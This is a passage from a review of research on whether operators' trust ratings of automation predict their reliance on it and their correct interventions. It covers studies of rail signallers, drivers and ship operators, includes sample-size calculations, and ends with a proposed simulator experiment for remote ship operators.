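Trust can't be observed directly, so researchers check whether ratings change when trust should. Ratings do reflect large differences in reliability. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people worked with automation of varying reliability, and those with more reliable automation gave higher ratings after 40 trials (p < 0.001). In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people chose between uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions with help from an automated adviser. Their trust averaged 3.14 out of 5 when the adviser was 90% reliable and 2.30 when it was 65% reliable. The experimenters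 had told one group that the adviser was "highly reliable" and the other that it was "only reasonably reliable", so some of the difference may reflect the instructions.

Ratings are less useful for comparing individuals. People's general propensity to trust automation also affected their ratings after the 40 trials. In Song and colleagues' study of seafarers' ratings of an autonomous ship, stable differences between people explained more of the variance than the stage of the encounter, the ship's manoeuvre and the seafarers' backgrounds combined.

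It is also unclear what people base their ratings on. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), people supervised a simulated pasteurisation plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) repeated the experiment at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. This time, failures had relatively little effect on trust. The best predictor of the students' trust throughout was how dependable they thought the system was, which contradicts the original account of how trust develops. If people doing the same task can base their trust on different things, two operators who both answer 5 may not mean the same thing.

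### How often people rely on automation they trust

Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between people's trust in the automation and their use of it. When people distrusted the automation, they ran the plant by hand. The researchers concluded that trust ratings could help predict how operators divide the work between themselves and the machine.

That conclusion is based on small samples. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists two correlations from the 1996 paper, 0.71 and −0.16, each based on six operators. With one data point per operator, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to reach significance, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from −0.24 to 0.97. If the researchers pooled several ratings from each operator, the interval would be different, but the result would still come from only six people. The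 Tsukuba replication doesn't settle whether trust predicts manual control, because its main conclusions are about how trust develops.

Patton collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation or agreement with its advice. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, which means the two measures share about 2% of their variance (0.15 squared). Weighting the listed correlations by number of participants gives an average of about 0.16, so small studies don't explain the low average. However, several of the correlations come from the same people, so the 25 results are not all independent.

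The published version of this review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In the experiments it covers that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Trust ratings can therefore rise when a system improves even if people have not yet changed what they do.

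Poor measurement explains only part of the weak correlation. If noise made up half the variance in the ratings and half the variance in the behaviour, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.30, meaning they share 9% of their variance.

Other influences on behaviour explain this better. In three experiments of her own, Patton found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. A trust rating alone doesn't measure an operator's self-confidence, but one more question would.

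Workload also matters. In the USAARL study mentioned earlier, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators performed four tasks at once and could hand any of them over to automation. Neither their general trust in automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how long they left it on. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when they were busy. They also used automation that was 70% reliable about as much as automation that was 90% reliable. Trials lasted only five minutes, and 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of trust.

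### Rail signallers at work

Most participants in these experiments supervised unfamiliar systems for an hour or two. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched experienced British rail signallers doing their ordinary jobs. The signallers used Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It does not indicate which route it will set next. Signallers monitor it and step in briefly when they expect a poor decision, so their work is fairly similar to a remote operator's.

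The researchers observed 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of the system, and coded each one's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening, but the time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19% across individuals. Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements, including "I trust ARS".

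Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who had worked at the same workstation at the same time of day, to allow for differences in traffic. They placed eight in a low-intervention group and five in a high-intervention group, and excluded the six in between. The low-intervention group trusted ARS more (p < 0.05). They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Signallers who monitored a lot did not differ in trust from those who monitored little.

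This evidence is useful because it comes from a real control room, but it is fragile. Comparing three kinds of activity on 19 statements takes 57 tests, of which about three would be significant by chance. The researchers found nine, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, though it could explain any one of them. One signaller had chosen not to use ARS. If he was among the five in the high-intervention group, he alone may account for much of the difference. Another signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on trouble-free days, intervened much more on one day than on the other.

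The researchers did not judge whether any intervention was right. They treat interventions as disuse of the automation, but suggest that some signallers may have stepped in early to prevent a problem. Among signallers who distrust the system, those who prevent delays would look the same in these data as those who cause them.

### When people intervene

Correlations across people may understate how well ratings predict one person's behaviour over time. Suppose one operator usually rates the system 6 and takes over when the rating drops to 5, while another usually rates it 3 and takes over at 2. A one-point drop from an operator's usual rating would predict every takeover, but comparing the two operators' usual ratings would not show who is about to intervene.

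Patton lists three slightly negative correlations between trust and use across the 18 people in Lee and Moray's 1992 process-control experiment. Lee and Moray's equation for changes over time did explain most of the variance in reliance, but it included factors other than trust. In the driving experiment in *How Can I Trust You?*, average trust and average reliance both fell when the drive became riskier, but group averages can't show whether the drivers who lost the most trust were the ones who took over.

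Trust may also affect how quickly people react. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) gave 48 drivers a trust questionnaire and split them at the average score into high-trust and low-trust groups. The drivers then sat in a simulated automated car for 30 minutes while a video played, and had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared. The high-trust group missed more pedestrians and reacted more slowly than the low-trust group, mainly in the first ten minutes.

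The drivers gave their ratings before they drove, so their behaviour in the simulator could not have influenced the scores used to group them. The experiment therefore comes close to showing that a rating can predict missed interventions. But a driver can brake for a pedestrian without judging whether the automation is wrong, and the researchers did not count needless braking. A remote operator who has already heard an alert faces a different problem from these drivers, though one who has to notice an encounter without an alert may well be slower for the same reason they were.

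### Why a rating can predict takeovers but not accuracy

Take operators A and B from the earlier example, and add a third who is just as skilled but whose readiness to take over lies between theirs. Suppose A rates the system 2, the new operator 4 and B 6, so that the ratings match their readiness perfectly. Their results depend on how many of the system's plans are bad:

| | Rating 2 | Rating 4 | Rating 6 |
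|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans caught | 90% | 74% | 50% |
| Sound plans overridden | 50% | 26% | 10% |
| Takeovers, if half the plans are bad | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy, if half the plans are bad | 70% | 74% | 70% |
| Accuracy, if 48 of 1,000 plans are bad | 52% | 74% | 88% |
| Total cost, if 48 of 1,000 are bad and a miss costs 50 times as much as a needless takeover | 716 | 874 | 1,295 |

When half the plans are bad, the trust ratings predict takeovers perfectly but don't correlate with accuracy. When bad plans are rare, the most trusting operator is the most accurate but also does the most harm. The same three operators could therefore show a positive, negative or zero relationship between trust and good supervision, depending on the mix of plans and the measure of success.

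Calibrated trust helps operators intervene more accurately if they know which encounters are difficult for the system, such as those with several ships in the earlier example. But most of the system's plans in those encounters were also sound, so operators still need navigational skill as well as calibrated trust to recognise a bad one.

In the experiment with the automated adviser, trust changed without any clear change in how well people caught errors. Those with the more reliable adviser trusted it much more and accepted good advice slightly more often, but overall the groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected bad advice (p = 0.11). The experimenters had asked participants to judge on every mission whether the adviser's information was accurate, so everyone had to check it however much they trusted the adviser. Operators who check every plan may likewise behave much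 the same at quite different levels of trust. In the groups that saw the most detailed explanations, however, people with the more reliable adviser caught somewhat fewer errors, so checking did not entirely remove the risk of relying on it too much.

### What the ship studies can show

The strongest maritime correlations come from the two experiments by Pharmer and colleagues with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. Psychology students, 72 in one experiment and 56 in the other, steered a ship on their own computers and chose whether to follow the aid's advice. At the end they rated their trust in the aid out of 10.

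The correlation between trust and following the advice was 0.45 in one experiment. In the other it was 0.59 for students who saw the aid's confidence and 0.67 for those who didn't. These correlations are well above Patton's average, but trust still accounts for less than half of the variation in behaviour. The students rated their trust after 40 encounters with feedback, so they may have based their ratings partly on how often they had followed the aid.

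Trust predicted performance less well. Its correlation with the overall score was 0.36, which the researchers report as not significant. A correlation of that size would be significant with 72 people, so either no more than about 30 answered the trust question or one of the figures is wrong. Even a significant positive correlation would not show good judgement, because the aid was right in seven out of eight of its recommendations to turn, and students could score well by following nearly every recommendation.

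In the 72-person experiment, students barely distinguished good advice from bad, following 72% of correct recommendations to turn and 68% of wrong ones. In the other experiment, the figures were about 75% and 57%. Pharmer and colleagues did not report whether students with higher or lower trust were better at rejecting wrong recommendations.

The students also followed the aid less often on harder problems, where it made more errors. They followed it 81% of the time on easy problems and 64% on the hardest. The researchers attribute this to a loss of trust, which is plausible, but they collected only one trust rating per student, at the end, so they could not check whether trust was lower on the hard problems.

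Brandsæter and Madsen scored the officers' interventions in Storfjorden as right or wrong, but they compared accuracy with self-reported understanding of the system, not with trust. They found no clear connection, whereas the rail signallers who intervened less reported better understanding. If the trust scores that Madsen and colleagues published came from the same sessions, the researchers could match each officer's trust with their accuracy. This would hardly be worthwhile with only seven officers, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

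A standard approximation gives the number of people, n, needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

| True correlation | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 350 |
| 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.45 | about 36 |
| 0.60 | about 19 |

If the true correlation between trust ratings and correct interventions were 0.30, an experiment with seven officers would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting it. The 26 seafarers in Song and colleagues' experiment could not intervene, so it provides no correlation between ratings and interventions. The maritime evidence therefore doesn't establish whether trust ratings predict correct interventions moderately well or not at all.

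### Ratings or behaviour?

A trust rating takes one question and a few seconds, needs no equipment, and can be repeated on every watch. Ratings also respond to changes in reliability faster than behaviour does, so a fall across many operators after a software update could be an early sign that something is wrong with the new version. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) warns that a measure of reliance may capture only reliance. Ratings can help to explain the behaviour, such as why an operator never takes over.

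Behavioural measures are closer than trust ratings to what matters for safety. In the pedestrian experiment, drivers who looked at the road more detected more pedestrians, and adding the time spent looking ahead to the model raised the explained variance in accuracy from about 10% to 30%. A centre that relied on ratings would have missed the changes in behaviour found in two other studies. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), information that improved drivers' awareness of the traffic changed their behaviour but not their reported trust. The process-control students who saw an early failure kept up their extra checking after their trust had recovered.

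For a remote operator, useful measures would include:

- whether the operator looked at the radar and cameras before accepting a plan
- whether they checked the vessels that affected the manoeuvre
- how much time was left when they took over

None of these proves that the operator understood the traffic, and an early takeover may just be a hasty one.

Behavioural measures also need to record whether the operator's decision was correct. Ranes and colleagues recommend several measures for aviation, including intervention and reliance. They define intervention as taking manual control even when the automation is accurate, and reliance as leaving it alone even when it makes mistakes. Counting only takeovers has the same problem as collecting only ratings, because both numbers can rise or fall without any change in how well operators recognise bad plans.

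### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could answer all three questions about ratings with one large simulator experiment. Trained navigators or remote operators would supervise a ship through a series of encounters in which some of the system's plans were bad. Experts would score each plan in advance, so that the operators' actions could not influence the scores. The researchers could keep encounters on which the experts disagreed, but would analyse them separately. In some encounters the system would miss a vessel and give no alert, so that the researchers would not overrate operators who only respond to alerts.

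Operators would rate their trust twice in each encounter, once before seeing the plan and once after reading it but before deciding. The earlier rating measures their general trust in the system in this traffic. The later one may do little more than record the decision they are about to make, since an operator who has just spotted a dangerous turn will give a low rating and then take over. If only the later rating predicts correct interventions, it could still be used to prompt a call to a colleague, but it would not help a manager choose who needs training. Operators should also estimate the chance that the system will handle the encounter correctly. A separate group should give no ratings, to show whether being asked for them makes people more careful.

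Each operator needs to face enough bad plans. With only four, as in Storfjorden, chance affects each operator's sensitivity so much that it can hide a connection with trust. Suppose operators catch 70% of bad plans on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between them, and that the true correlation between trust and sensitivity has a size of 0.30:

| Bad plans per operator | Correlation the researchers would expect to see | Operators needed |
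|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | about 270 |
| 12 | 0.23 | about 150 |
| 24 | 0.26 | about 120 |

The 85 operators in the standard calculation would be enough only if the experiment measured each operator's sensitivity without error. Adding bad plans is easier than finding more navigators, but operators would distrust the system if too high a share of its plans were bad. If 12 of 48 plans were bad and each encounter took ten minutes, each operator would need about eight hours, spread over two days. Takeover rates would probably still be too high to apply directly to a real centre.

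The analysis should separate differences between operators from changes within one operator. Across operators, the researchers would correlate average trust with sensitivity and specificity separately, since accuracy alone can hide a trade-off between them. Within each operator, they would calculate how often a randomly chosen bad plan received a lower rating than a randomly chosen sound one. This figure would be 50% if the ratings were unrelated to plan quality. For an operator with the d′ of 1.28 used in the earlier examples, it would be about 82% if the ratings captured everything the operator had noticed.

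Finally, the researchers should test whether trust ratings improve predictions based on gaze, checking and takeover times. One laboratory probably couldn't test about 150 navigators for two days each, so several would have to run the same encounters and share the experts' scores.
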